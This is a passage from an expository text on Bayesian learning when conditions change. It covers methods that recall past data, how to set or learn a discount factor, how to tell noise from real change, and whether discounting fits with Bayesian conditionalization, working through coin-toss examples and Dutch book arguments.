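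## The case for recalling selected past evidence

Discounting and resetting both treat old tosses as less relevant than recent ones. That suits a coin that wears down, but not one that someone takes away and later brings back. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) gives the example of a cloud service whose load depends on which groups of customers are connected. When the same groups reconnect, data from their last visit are more useful than data from an hour ago.

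Bousquet and Warmuth (2002), in *Tracking a Small Set of Experts by Mixing Past Posteriors*, studied returning to old beliefs when a forecaster relies on many experts and the best expert keeps changing but always comes from a small pool. Forecasters usually stay adaptable by mixing a little of the initial prior into their current beliefs at each step. Adamskiy, Warmuth and Koolen (2012), in *Putting Bayes to sleep*, compare this to a weak restart and explain that mixing in all the past posteriors works better when models that predicted well before are likely to do so again.

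Recalling past evidence helps more when old conditions are harder to relearn. Milan, Veness and colleagues (2016) tested it in *The Forget-me-not Process* with a bag of seven coins of unknown bias. An opponent secretly drew a coin, tossed it about 200 times on average, then drew again, for 5,000 tosses in all. They measured regret, here the extra logarithmic loss compared with a forecaster who always knows the current coin's bias. Static updating had a regret of 784, a method that starts afresh after each change had 157, and one that could also reuse its past models had 148. Nearly all the improvement came from allowing for change, because a coin's bias takes few tosses to relearn. For images of handwritten digits, which the learner modelled with a neural network, starting afresh was no better than static updating (both had an average loss of 94.1), but reusing past models cut the loss to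 86.1.

### Bayes with Adaptive Memory

Nassar and colleagues developed a method called Bayes with Adaptive Memory, or BAM, which chooses among past data instead of past models. The learner stores its data in batches and gives each stored batch a weight w between 0 and 1. When a new batch arrives, it first builds a prior from the stored ones:

prior ∝ baseline prior × (likelihood of batch 1)^w₁ × (likelihood of batch 2)^w₂ × …

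It then updates this prior on the new batch in the usual way. Several familiar methods correspond to particular choices of weights.

| Weights on the stored batches | Method |
|---|---|
| All 1 | Static updating |
| The same number between 0 and 1 for all | Power prior |
| Smaller by a constant factor for each batch further back | Exponential discounting of past data |
| 1 since the last change point, 0 before it | Reset at a change point |
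| All 0 | Return to the baseline prior |

BAM chooses the weights afresh for each new batch and, to keep the search simple, allows only 0 and 1. It looks for the choice with the highest score:

score = log p(new batch | chosen batches) − c × √(2 D(prior‖baseline prior))

The first term measures how well the prior built from the chosen batches predicts the new batch. The second is a complexity penalty that favours priors close to the baseline, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence and c sets the penalty's strength. A past batch is therefore worth including only if it improves the prediction enough to outweigh any increase in the penalty.

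### Three stored batches of tosses

Suppose a learner with a uniform baseline prior has stored three batches of 20 tosses. The first two come from the 75% coin and have 15 heads each. The third comes from the 25% coin and has five heads. The next batch comes from the 75% coin again and has six heads in eight tosses. The table shows the probability of that batch's exact sequence under each possible prior.

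| Chosen batches | Prior | Probability of the new batch |
|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.0040 |
| One from the 75% coin | Beta(16, 6) | 0.0095 |
| Both from the 75% coin | Beta(31, 11) | 0.0102 |
| The one from the 25% coin | Beta(6, 16) | 0.0005 |
| One from each coin | Beta(21, 21) | 0.0042 |
| All three | Beta(36, 26) | 0.0067 |

With only three batches, the learner can check every combination. For longer histories, Nassar and colleagues use a greedy search that starts with no batches, repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most, and stops when no addition helps. In this example, with no penalty, the search adds the two batches from the 75% coin, one at a time. It then stops because adding the third batch would lower the probability from 0.0102 to 0.0067.

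The posterior is Beta(37, 13), which gives heads a probability of 74% with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A reset would give 70% with a standard deviation of 14 points, and static updating would give 60%. Halving the weight of old data with each new batch would give 55%, because the most recent stored batch is the misleading one.

The learner recalls less as the penalty grows. With c = 0.1 it still chooses both batches from the 75% coin, with c = 0.5 it chooses only one, and with c = 1 it chooses none.

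### A moving success rate and changing gravity

Nassar and colleagues compared BAM with other methods on the success rate that swings between 20% and 80%, where static updating had settled near the average. Each value between the extremes comes up twice in every 100-step cycle, so BAM soon has plenty of relevant evidence to recall. The change-point method of Adams and MacKay tracked the rate fairly well but with a slight delay, and its uncertainty jumped whenever it reset. BAM had no such delay, and its uncertainty rose less when the rate returned to familiar values. Without a penalty, BAM's estimates were more erratic than the change-point method's, but a penalty of c = 0.1 made them smoother and more uncertain.

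The comparison also included a learner with a discount factor of 0.8. Its estimate lags by about four steps, and this lag alone causes errors of up to 7 percentage points when the rate is changing fastest. The results are plots without summary error figures, so they support BAM's advantage in timing better than they support any claim about its overall accuracy.

In the second experiment, BAM and a competing learner each had to swing a hinged pole upright by moving the simulated cart it was attached to. Gravity changed from Earth's to Neptune's, Mars's, Neptune's, Mars's and back to Earth's, with 15 attempts at each stage. The learners were given the time of each change but not the new gravity. Both used a conjugate regression model to predict the motion and planned with those predictions. After the first attempt at each new stage, BAM selected earlier attempts to include in its prior, while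 the other learner returned to its baseline prior. The two did about equally well the first time they encountered a planet's gravity. When that gravity returned, BAM recovered high scores quickly, while the other learner again needed several attempts.

In a harder version, the learner had 60 attempts and was not told when gravity changed, which happened three times. The change-point method's score dropped sharply each time it reset and had to relearn. BAM adapted faster once gravity returned to an earlier value. A combination of the two methods searched for new weights only after detecting a change, and it did about as well as BAM with roughly five searches instead of 60. This is good evidence that recalling past evidence reduces relearning when earlier conditions return exactly, though the results for both versions are averages of only five runs.

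The clearest numbers come from a test on handwritten digits. The stored data consisted of 32 batches of 1,875 images, each batch rotated by its own random angle. For each new angle, BAM received ten labelled images and used them to choose among the stored batches. It classified 71.8% of test images correctly, compared with 55% for a linear model trained on all the batches together. The new angles didn't have to match the stored ones exactly, so recall can also help when conditions are only similar.

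### Later results

*Flow-Corrected Thompson Sampling for Non-Stationary Contextual Bandits* (Naghdi and Baheri, 2026) describes a learner that stores a separate posterior for each set of conditions. When prediction errors grow too large, the learner checks which stored posterior best predicts the recent data and reloads it, or starts a new one if none predicts well enough. When conditions follow a cycle, the learner instead weights old observations by how close their point in the cycle is to the current one. The table gives the average regret, or total expected reward lost, over 2,000 rounds of choosing among five options.

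| Learner | Three recurring sets of conditions | 200-round cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of matching evidence | 58 | 172 |
| Restart every 400 rounds | 141 | 452 |
| Last 200 observations only | 320 | 427 |
| Discounting, λ = 0.995 | 378 | 368 |
| Static updating | 477 | 344 |

In the cyclical test, static updating beat every method of forgetting because the long-run average was at least a reasonable guess. The test was about as favourable to recall as possible, because the recall method was given the length of the cycle in advance and the conditions repeated exactly.

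Keeping more data does not help by itself. In another of Naghdi and Baheri's simulations, the options' values moved steadily in one direction. A learner that kept about five times as much old data as the learner with a 200-observation window had a regret of 101, worse than the windowed learner's. When it adjusted each old reward for the estimated trend, its regret fell to 38.

Gafni and colleagues worked out how much recalling past evidence can reduce error in theory. Suppose T noisy readings have a mean that changes S times but takes only M different values. The total error of a learner that starts afresh after each change grows like √(ST), even if it knows when the changes occur, while the error of one that correctly pools all readings with the same mean grows like √(MT). With 100 changes among four values, these rates differ by a factor of five.

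Their algorithm achieves the smaller rate, up to logarithmic factors, without knowing the changes or the values. This works only if the number of changes grows no faster than about √T, since the learner needs some readings after each change to recognise the conditions. They prove that no method can avoid this limit, up to logarithmic factors.

They also tested the algorithm on an electronic nose, using a year of sensor readings at three concentrations of a chemical. It beat exponential discounting, a method that starts afresh after each detected change, and a method that averages stored models. The readings were real, but the researchers arranged them so that the same three concentrations kept returning.

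### The price of recall

BAM gives up the main convenience of conjugate updating because the learner has to store its old batches separately. Each batch of coin tosses still needs only two totals, but the number of batches grows without limit. Nassar and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Milan and colleagues had already limited their learner to 15 stored models in the coin test. It skipped near-duplicates and deleted the oldest model when storage was full. Its regret was 148.4, compared with 147.8 with no limit. But the test had only seven coins, which fit easily into 15 places. With more conditions than places, the learner would again delete evidence by age.

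Checking every subset of the stored batches is also impractical in a long history, because there are 2^(t−1) subsets at step t. The greedy search computes at most 6,105 scores for 110 batches. An even faster version scores each batch separately and keeps the best, but it did much worse on the rotated digits.

Greedy search can miss batches that help only in combination. Suppose the new batch has five heads and five tails. Adding only a batch from the 75% coin, or only one from the 25% coin, lowers the new batch's probability, so the search stops without adding either. Adding both would more than double the probability. But 20 tosses of each coin are no evidence that the current coin is fair. Any combination that predicts the new batch well gets a high score, whether or not the data come from the same conditions, so a more thorough search can give worse results.

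The most serious risk is overfitting, because BAM uses the new batch twice, first to choose the prior and then to update it. Suppose the learner has the same three stored batches, and the new batch is a single toss of the 75% coin that lands tails, which happens one time in four. The batch from the 25% coin predicts a tail best, so the learner chooses it and ends up with Beta(6, 17). It now estimates the probability of heads at 26%, more than five standard deviations below the true value. A penalty of c = 0.1 doesn't prevent this. The learner has recalled 20 misleading tosses because of one tail, but it updates as if it had chosen them independently of that tail.

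Larger batches reduce the risk, since they are less likely to resemble the wrong coin by chance. A learner could also average the predictions from all eight choices of data, weighting each by how well it predicted the tail, which would put the probability of heads at 48%. This is closer to applying Bayes' rule to the uncertain choice, but it is impractical with many batches. Duran-Martin and colleagues class BAM's weighting as ad hoc, unlike methods that calculate a posterior over the possible weights.

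Gafni and colleagues avoid using the same readings twice by splitting the data. Odd-numbered readings determine which old data to recall, and only even-numbered readings enter the estimate. This halves the data available for each task but increases the total error by only a constant factor.

The analysis also shows how errors can build up slowly. If the learner misses a brief change, it stores a batch that mixes two sets of conditions and repeats the error every time it recalls that batch. The algorithm therefore limits the total influence of any stored batch. In simulations, more reuse always helped when the records were clean, but when they were contaminated, the error fell at first as reuse increased and then rose.

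### When surprising data are obsolete

A learner with limited storage must select which observations to keep before it is clear which will be needed. One option is to keep the most informative ones, as Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy did with their decision trees. For classification, their rule retires the points whose category the model predicts most confidently and keeps the uncertain ones. This makes sense when the data are stable, because the uncertain points show where the boundary between categories lies.

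Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy warn that, under drift, such a rule can keep obsolete points because they look surprising. Suppose a learner has seen 100 tosses of the 75% coin followed by 100 of the 25% coin, and now correctly estimates the bias at 25%. If it has room for ten raw tosses and keeps the ones its current estimate makes least likely, it will keep only heads. About 75 of the 100 heads on record came from the old coin, so roughly three quarters of the tosses it keeps will be obsolete. Keeping the ten latest tosses would have avoided this.

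Discounting the retired data could then do more harm than good. It normally works because retired points are less relevant than active ones, but here the retired points may be the better guide to the present. BAM's score instead favours old data that make the new batch less surprising. But BAM can only choose from stored data, so it can't recover useful data that the learner didn't keep. Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy did not test how badly their rule fails under drift, but they concluded that the problem needs a more sophisticated rule.

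## How fast to forget, and what forgetting costs when nothing changes

Every method that lets old evidence fade has a setting for how readily it fades, be it a discount factor, a drift variance or a hazard rate. The discount factor, λ, is the easiest to analyse. A low λ lets the estimate catch up sooner after a change, but leaves it noisy for as long as the coin stays the same.

### Delay against noise

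After a long history, the discounted estimate of the chance of heads is a weighted average of all past tosses:

estimate = (1 − λ) × (latest toss + λ × the one before + λ² × the one before that + …)

If the coin has a fixed bias p, each toss has a variance of p(1 − p). The variance of the estimate is that number times the sum of the squared weights, which comes to

p(1 − p) × (1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

For the 75% coin, more tosses don't reduce the standard deviation below 9.9 percentage points with λ = 0.9 or 4.4 points with λ = 0.98. With static updating, it falls to 1.4 points after 1,000 tosses and keeps falling.

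The discounted estimate has the same variance as a plain average of (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) tosses. For λ = 0.9 that is 19 tosses, although the effective memory is only 10. The numbers differ because a toss discounted to half counts as half a toss of evidence but adds only a quarter of a full toss's variance. Two such tosses together carry the weight of one full toss with half its variance. The effective memory measures how much weight the stored evidence has relative to the next toss, while the larger number measures how noisy the estimate is.

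Early in a history, a learner can calculate the larger number as N²/C. Here N is the evidence weight, leaving out the baseline prior, and C is the sum of the squared weights. Kazi, Adams and Cohen (2025), in *Online Spectral Density Estimation*, give the update for C:

C → λ²C + 1

The learner's posterior doesn't reflect the larger number. With λ = 0.9 and a stable 75% coin, the posterior is typically something like Beta(7.5, 2.5), which has a standard deviation of 13 points, while the standard deviation of the learner's estimate is actually 9.9 points. The posterior is wider than it would need to be if the coin were known to be stable.

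How much noise is worth accepting depends on how often the coin changes. Suppose someone swaps the 75% and 25% coins at regular intervals. The table gives the long-run root-mean-square error in the predicted chance of heads, in percentage points.

| λ | No swaps | Swap every 1,000 tosses | Swap every 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 16.7 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 10.6 | 15.2 |
| 0.97 | 5.3 | 8.4 | 20.3 |
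| 0.99 | 3.1 | 11.6 | 24.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The best λ is about 0.965 with a swap every 1,000 tosses and about 0.89 with a swap every 100. When the estimate has time to settle between swaps, a good approximation is

1 − λ ≈ d / √(p(1 − p) × L)

where d is the size of each change and L is the number of tosses between changes. If swaps become four times as rare, the learner should discount half as much per toss.

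### U-shaped error curves

Anagnostopoulos and Gramacy found the same pattern with their decision trees. They modified the artificial function of five inputs from their earlier test so that one of its terms grew and shrank smoothly over time. At each step they tested the tree on five new points from the current function, then updated the tree. They repeated this for values of λ from 0 to 1 and averaged the results over 100 runs.

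The error was high at both ends of the range of λ and lowest in between. The best λ was about 0.8 when the term went through a full cycle every 1,000 steps, and about 0.97 when it did so every 10,000 steps. Those values correspond to effective memories of 5 and 33 retired points. They don't carry over directly to the coin, because λ applied only to the retired points and the active points always counted in full.

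Very mild discounting can be enough. Kazi and colleagues tracked the main frequency in the velocity of an instrument drifting with ocean currents. This frequency changes with the instrument's latitude. With λ = 0.9999, an effective memory of 10,000 observations, their estimate responded to the changes much better than with λ = 1.

### Learning λ from one-step predictions

The formula for the best λ needs the size and frequency of the changes, which are seldom known. An alternative is to choose λ by how well it predicts. One simple scheme runs several learners side by side, each with its own λ, and adds up the log probability that each gave to every toss before seeing it. The learner with the highest total has the most suitable λ so far.

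A learner can use these scores to detect a memory that is too long much faster than one that is too short. On a stable coin, it takes well over a hundred tosses on average for the scores to favour λ = 0.98 over λ = 0.9 by 20 to 1. After a swap, about 15 tosses are enough to favour λ = 0.9 by the same margin.

Instead of running several learners, one can adjust a single λ after each observation. Kazi and colleagues do this by gradient steps:

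new λ = old λ + step size × (slope of the log likelihood with respect to λ)

To calculate the slope, the learner stores one extra number for each total S, its derivative S′ with respect to λ. When the total changes from S to λS + x, the derivative changes from S′ to λS′ + S. In simulations, λ fell sharply at a change point and then climbed back, and the step size made little difference to the estimates.

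Chiuso, Dörfler and Moffat (2026), in *Forgetting While Remembering, an Invariant Online Data-Driven Predictive Control Formulation*, apply the idea to a controller that learns a model of a machine while operating it. The model's parameters θ follow

new θ = α × old θ + √(1 − α²) × random change

where the random change has the same variance Q as the baseline prior. If α is 1, the machine never changes, and if α is 0, its past parameters are no guide to the present ones. Before any data, the variance of θ stays at α²Q + (1 − α²)Q = Q, whatever α is. A learner with no fresh data therefore returns to its baseline prior, while under a random walk its uncertainty would grow without limit.

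After each measurement, the controller scores its one-step prediction by

log Λ + ε²/Λ

where ε is the prediction error and Λ is the variance it expected that error to have. Lower is better. An error much larger than expected usually pushes α down, which makes the controller learn faster. Since one error is weak evidence, each adjustment uses a running average of the slopes, with a weight of one tenth on the latest.

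Chiuso and colleagues simulated a machine that gradually turned into a very different one and back over 1,000 steps. The controller followed its target well, but only with a penalty on actions whose results were uncertain. They didn't compare a self-tuning α with a fixed one, so the benefit of the tuning remains untested.

### A prior on the discount factor

A more Bayesian option is to treat λ as another unknown. Masegosa, Ramos-López and colleagues, in *Learning Latent Variable Models from Non-Stationary Data Streams*, give λ a prior and estimate it afresh for every batch of data. They call this a hierarchical power prior. The exact calculation isn't conjugate, so they use an approximation that keeps the simple updates. For a coin learner that holds Beta(a, b) and receives a new batch, the algorithm is as follows:

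1. Start with λ = 0.5.
2. Form the prior Beta(λa + 1 − λ, λb + 1 − λ), which is stabilised forgetting towards the uniform distribution.
3. Add the batch's heads and tails to get a provisional posterior q.
4. Calculate ω = D(q‖uniform) − D(q‖Beta(a, b)) + γ, where D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence.
5. Set λ to 1/(1 − e^(−ω)) − 1/ω.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until λ settles, then keep the last q as the posterior.

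Step 4 checks whether the new posterior is closer to the old one or to the uniform distribution. If it is closer to the old one, ω is positive and λ rises above 0.5. The constant γ represents the prior on λ. Masegosa and colleagues set it to 0.1, which makes that prior almost flat.

Suppose the learner that holds Beta(76, 26) sees only five heads in the next 20 tosses. The value of λ falls from 0.5 to 0.28, 0.12 and 0.05, then settles near 0.025. The posterior is then about Beta(7.9, 16.6), which gives heads a probability of 32%, compared with 66% under static updating.

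Suppose instead that the 20 tosses include 15 heads, as the old estimate would suggest. λ settles at about 0.64, so the learner gives up more than a third of its old evidence after a batch that agreed with it. The evidence weight falls from 102 to 86. This happens because D(q‖uniform) grows only with the logarithm of the evidence, while λ gets close to 1 only if ω is large. Raising γ to 48 would lift λ to 0.98 for this batch, but also for the batch with five heads, so the learner would miss the swap.

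In a test much like our example, Masegosa and colleagues used batches of 100 tosses from a coin whose bias was 20% for 30 batches, then 50% for 30 and 80% for 40. The learned λ dropped at both changes and the estimates followed the true bias almost exactly, while learners with λ fixed at 0.9 or 0.99 lagged behind. Large batches make this test easy, because even a learner that forgot everything before each batch would have a standard error of only 4 to 5 percentage points. Between changes, the formulas give a λ of roughly two thirds, which limits the evidence weight to about 300 tosses, compared with 10,000 for static updating by the end.

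They also tested the method on four real data sets. The scores are log likelihoods of held-out data, so higher (less negative) is better.

| Data | Static | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 | One learned λ | A learned λ for each parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity market | −44.91 | −43.92 | −44.80 | −40.05 | −40.02 |
| GPS tracks | −1.98 | −1.94 | −1.97 | −1.97 | −1.86 |
| Bank customers | −19.84 | −19.05 | −19.78 | −19.83 | −19.83 |
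| Conference abstracts | −4.07 | −4.02 | −4.06 | −4.01 | −4.00 |

Learning λ helped greatly on the electricity data. On the GPS data, it helped only when each parameter had its own λ, because some parameters kept changing while others were stable. On the bank data, where drift was slight and steady, a fixed λ of 0.9 beat every adaptive version. The held-out data came from the same batches as the training data, so the scores measure how well each method fitted the current period, not how well it forecast the next one.

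### Forgetting what one has learned about λ

A learner can accumulate too much evidence about λ. *The Hierarchical Adaptive Forgetting Variational Filter* describes a learner that holds one Beta distribution for λ and another for how fast to discount what it has learned about λ. Its designer, Vincent Moens, tested it on 200 yes-or-no observations whose success probability switched between 80% and 20% every 40 observations.

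The first version did not discount evidence about λ. As evidence for retaining data accumulated, the learner's memory kept growing, and each switch affected it less than the one before. This is the original problem of static updating, now in the learning of λ. The second version discounted evidence about λ at a fixed factor of 0.75. It detected the switches, but its memory never exceeded about five observations. Learning this second factor too gave a longer memory than the second version and more flexibility than the first.

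The extra level doesn't remove the need for a prior on λ. Moens compared two priors with a mean of 0.9, a weak Beta(0.9, 0.1) and a strong Beta(9, 1), on simulated readings with an abrupt change. With the weak prior, the learner built up a longer memory in stable periods and dropped it as soon as something unexpected happened. With the strong prior, its memory stayed close to 10 observations and it adapted more slowly. Moens recommends the weak prior when abrupt changes are likely and the strong one when the data may contain outliers.

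### Noise or change?

That advice assumes that someone already knows which kind of surprise to expect. Usually the learner has to work it out, which is the main difficulty in setting λ automatically. After a large error, the learner should change its estimate quickly if the world has changed, but hardly at all if the observation was just unusually noisy.

In a Kalman filter for a random walk, more drift and more noise both make the readings more erratic, but drift raises the ideal learning rate while noise lowers it. With a noise variance of 1 and a drift variance of 0.01, the learning rate settles at 0.095. Quadrupling the drift variance raises it to 0.18, while quadrupling the noise variance instead lowers it to 0.049.

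A long record can separate drift from noise. In this model, the difference between one reading and the next has variance W + 2V, where W is the drift variance and V the noise variance. Neighbouring differences have a covariance of −V, because a reading that is too high by chance produces a rise and then a fall, while drift produces no such reversal. The learner can therefore estimate V from the covariance, then subtract 2V from the variance of the differences to estimate W, but only if both stay constant for long enough.

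People also adjust how much they learn from a surprise. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (Shinohara, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on this. Behrens and colleagues showed in 2007 that the weight people give new information depends on how volatile their surroundings are. In 2019 Matthew Nassar and colleagues found that errors of similar size raised people's learning rates in a setting with change points but lowered them in a setting with outliers. So people respond to the likely cause of an error as well as its size. Piray and Daw proposed a model in 2021 that estimates volatility and noise together, and in 2024 they studied how people learn both at once.

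When experiments present jumps in the average and outliers in separate settings, people can learn which is more common. Shinohara and colleagues simulated a harder case with both in the same sequence. Readings varied around a hidden average between 0 and 100, with a standard deviation of 10. Occasionally the average jumped to a new random value, which was also the next reading. Equally often, the next reading was a random outlier and the average stayed the same. Jumps and outliers came from the same distribution, so no method could tell them apart from that reading alone.

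When the squared error is larger than the learner's expected variance, their method prepares a special update that assumes greater uncertainty about both the average and the noise, but waits for the next reading before choosing whether to use it. It then compares the special update with an ordinary one and keeps the one that makes the new reading less surprising. After a jump, the next reading is usually close to the surprising one, which favours the special update. An outlier is usually followed by a return to the old average, which favours the ordinary update.

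With jumps and outliers each occurring 1% of the time, the learner kept the special update after 66% of jumps and 12% of outliers. Shinohara and colleagues compared the learner with an adaptive Kalman filter and with constant forgetting, each at 51 settings. No setting of either method gave smaller errors than the learner both after jumps and after outliers. Because the learner waits, it had the largest error of the methods compared at the moment of a jump. When jumps and outliers each made up 5% of the readings, some settings of the simpler methods had lower overall error than the learner.

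A Bayesian model that knew the true rates of jumps and outliers had lower overall error in every condition, although it recovered less well from outliers. It wasn't the best possible Bayesian learner, because it merged its hypotheses into a single estimate and variance after each reading and so couldn't later reclassify a surprise as an outlier. A learner that kept the hypotheses separate, as Adams and MacKay's method does for run lengths, could also have waited for the next reading before classifying the surprise. The simulation is therefore good evidence for delaying the decision, but it doesn't show that delay works better than full Bayesian inference.

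### The cost on stable data

Ideally, an adaptive learner would stop forgetting when nothing changes, but Kazi and colleagues found that theirs kept forgetting. Even on stationary data, λ averaged about 0.9, which made the estimates noisier than necessary. For a stable coin, that would mean never doing better than the plain average of 19 tosses, even after thousands of tosses. One likely reason λ stayed low is that it can't go above 1, so random steps near that limit mostly push it down.

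Their remedy is to add a Beta(α, 1) prior on λ, which pulls it towards α/(1 + α). They found that α values of 1,000 or more performed similarly and made λ much steadier. With α = 1,000 the prior mean is 0.999, and for a stable coin, using that λ is as good as averaging about 2,000 tosses. In their example λ still dropped suddenly at the change point. Someone again has to choose a setting, now α, but a default λ close to 1 is safer on stable data than a default of 0.9.

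For some models, λ has no effect. *Adaptive Benign Overfitting (ABO)* (Ontaneda Mijares and Firoozye, 2026) studies regressions with more coefficients than stored observations. Such a model can usually fit every stored observation exactly, and the method uses the exact fit with the smallest coefficients. Discounting changes how much each error counts, but here all the errors are zero, so λ = 0.9 and λ = 1 give the same coefficients in exact arithmetic. The method also deletes its oldest observation whenever a new one arrives, so the number of stored observations determines how fast it forgets.

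## Whether forgetting is compatible with Bayesian rationality

Using a discount factor may give good predictions and still seem wrong in principle. Most Bayesians accept conditionalization, the rule that someone who learns E should take the old conditional probability P(A | E) as the new probability of any claim A. Once E has probability one, conditionalizing on further evidence never lowers that probability, so people who follow the rule keep what they have learned. A learner that multiplies its old counts by 0.9 seems to be discarding evidence that it has no reason to doubt.

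### The order of four tosses

Suppose a learner starts with counts of 1 and 1, multiplies both by λ = 0.9 before each toss, and sees two heads followed by two tails.

| After | Heads count | Tails count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 1.90 | 0.90 | 68% |
| HH | 2.71 | 0.81 | 77% |
| HHT | 2.44 | 1.73 | 59% |
| HHTT | 2.20 | 2.56 | 46% |

If the tails come first, the estimate after TTHH is 54%. Static updating gives 50% in both cases.

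For someone who is sure that the coin has a fixed bias, the eight-point difference is an error. Discounting gives up exchangeability, which is a mistake unless the learner thought beforehand that the coin might change.

### Bets against a planned discount

The standard argument for conditionalization uses a diachronic Dutch book, a set of bets made at different times that guarantees a loss to someone who considers each of them fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* credits this argument to David Lewis and notes that Paul Teller first reported it in 1973.

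A hypothetical learner prices bets with the fixed-bias model and a uniform prior, but plans to discount once the tosses begin. Before the first toss, it assigns a probability of 1/30 to HHTT and a conditional probability of 1/2 to heads on the fifth toss given HHTT. If HHTT occurs, however, its planned estimate for heads on the fifth toss is 0.462. A bookmaker who knows the plan sells it three bets.

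| The bet pays | If | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | the tosses are HHTT and then heads | $5.00 |
| $150 | the first four tosses are anything but HHTT | $145.00 |
| $11.40 | the first four tosses are HHTT | $0.38 |

The learner pays $150.38 for the first bet. If the first four tosses are anything but HHTT, it gets back $150 and loses 38 cents. If they are HHTT, it collects $11.40, and the bookmaker offers it $138.60 for a promise to pay $300 if the fifth toss is heads. The learner accepts because that price is fair at its 0.462 probability of heads. If the fifth toss is heads, the first bet pays the $300 the learner owes. Whether or not it is heads, the learner has again received $150 and lost 38 cents.

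The argument assumes that the learner values bets by their expected payoff in money and has committed in advance to an updating rule. Bas van Fraassen pointed out that a bookmaker has no sure profit against someone who departs from conditionalization without having planned to. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore concludes that the argument only counts against adopting a rival rule beforehand. This limit is important for a person who changes their mind, but it does little to defend learners that discount old evidence by a fixed rule, because a program with λ = 0.9 in its code has committed to that rule before the first toss.

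The bookmaker exploits the gap between 0.5 and 0.462. If the learner's conditional probability of heads after HHTT had been 0.462 from the start, it would have priced the bets differently and avoided the sure loss. The argument rules out combining a fixed-bias model with a plan to discount, but not discounting itself.

### Memory loss is a different problem

Nassar and colleagues sum up the trouble with static updating by quoting the philosopher Monton's *Sleeping Beauty and the forgetful Bayesian* (2002): "Such a Bayesian never forgets." That paper is about memory loss, not changing coins, and the line describes an ideal agent who has precise probabilities and changes them only by conditionalization.

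In Monton's example of forgetting, Fred wakes in a windowless room after a very long sleep. His clock reads 11 a.m., so he is confident that it is light outside. Then he drops the clock, and in the excitement he forgets whether it read a.m. or p.m. He rightly becomes less confident that it is light, even though he hasn't learned anything relevant. Losing evidence can therefore justify a change in belief.

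A learner whose coin may change need not forget in Monton's sense. The Kalman filter for a random walk, for example, conditionalizes on every reading and never forgets in this way. Yet once its learning rate has settled, old readings lose weight exactly as they do under constant discounting, because the quantity being tracked may have changed since they were taken. In the same way, someone can remember last year's train timetable perfectly and still not rely on it.

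Memory loss is a problem for a related principle called Reflection, which says that your probability for a claim, given that you will later assign it probability r, should be r. In William Talbott's 1991 counterexample, someone who had spaghetti last night is 99% sure of it now. They eat spaghetti about one night in ten and expect to have forgotten in a year what they ate last night, so their probability that they had spaghetti that night will then be about 10%. It would be absurd for them to adopt that figure today.

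Van Fraassen replied to such cases with the example of a breakfast croissant. In a year, his opinion about whether he ate it would be completely vague, covering every probability from 0 to 1, and his present confidence falls within that range. Monton objects that evidence could never remove this vagueness. Suppose van Fraassen later sees a reliable video of himself eating the croissant. On the usual account, he updates a vague opinion by conditionalizing each probability in the range, but conditionalizing can't raise a probability of 0, so he would remain completely undecided after watching the video.

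Frank Arntzenius's 2003 Shangri La example shows that even someone who forgets nothing can have this problem. A fair coin decides whether a traveller goes there through the mountains or by sea. Anyone who arrives by sea has their memory of the trip replaced with a false memory of mountains. Arntzenius argues that a traveller who is certain of the route while in the mountains should be only 50% sure of it on arrival, because the memory would be the same either way. In *Memory, Belief and Time*, Weatherson (2015) uses a variant of the story to argue that past facts can remain part of a person's evidence even if nothing about the person's current state distinguishes them from someone without that evidence.

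One way to handle lost evidence is to replace step-by-step conditionalization with a rule based on an "ur-prior", a permanent starting distribution. Meacham's *Ur-Priors, Conditionalization, and Ur-Prior Conditionalization* compares several versions. In a simple one, a person's current beliefs are always the ur-prior conditioned on the evidence they have now. In the earlier example of 100 tosses, the first 40 included 28 heads and the other 60 included 47. A learner with a uniform ur-prior who loses the record of the first 40 should move from Beta(76, 26) to Beta(48, 14). This is a good rule for accidental loss, but it doesn't justify deleting the 40 tosses on purpose.

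Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, rejects Reflection as a requirement of rationality and considers the Dutch book argument for it fallacious. But Maher also argues that, under suitable conditions, it is irrational to implement a shift that violates Reflection, and that conditionalization follows as a special case. Talbott's diner only foresees a loss of memory, whereas someone who sets λ to 0.9 chooses the shift. Examples of memory loss therefore can't justify discounting, and its defenders have to show that the old tosses have become less relevant.

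Philosophers also dispute whether diachronic Dutch books prove anything, since a similar set of bets "proves" Reflection despite the counterexamples. Christopher Hitchcock argued that in the spaghetti case the bookmaker has an unfair advantage, because he has to remember bets that the diner has forgotten. That objection doesn't apply to David Christensen's example of a drug that will convince you that you can fly but leave your memory intact. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate bets that expose incoherence from bets that only exploit self-doubt, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* contends that the test misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Some philosophers go further and deny that rationality constrains how beliefs at different times fit together. *Time-Slice Epistemology for Bayesians* argues that the most promising Bayesian versions of this view have failed, though it sketches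 a new one. A discounter could appeal to these doubts, but there is a better reply.

### A prior over whole sequences

Any rule that gives a probability for the next toss after every possible history also gives a probability for every sequence. One just multiplies the predictions together. For the learner in the table above,

P(HHTT) = 1/2 × 1.9/2.8 × 0.81/3.52 × 1.729/4.168 ≈ 3.24%

These products can serve as the learner's prior over sequences. Conditioning that prior on HHTT gives heads a probability of 46% on the next toss, as the discounting rule does, so a learner who discounts is still conditioning on a prior. That prior is not exchangeable, because it gives HTHT a probability of only 3.05%, less than it gives HHTT. The fixed-bias model with a uniform prior gives both sequences 3.33%.

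Berti, Dreassi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian predictive inference without a prior*, base an approach to statistics on this fact. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, the predictions determine a single distribution over infinite sequences, even when the data are not just heads and tails. A forecaster can therefore choose the predictions directly, without selecting a prior over a parameter. *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* also notes that one can bypass the model of the parameter for any kind of dependence in the data.

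The reply does protect the discounting learner from the bookmaker. If the learner takes all its betting prices from this one distribution over sequences, its plan agrees with its conditional probabilities, so the 38-cent trick no longer works.

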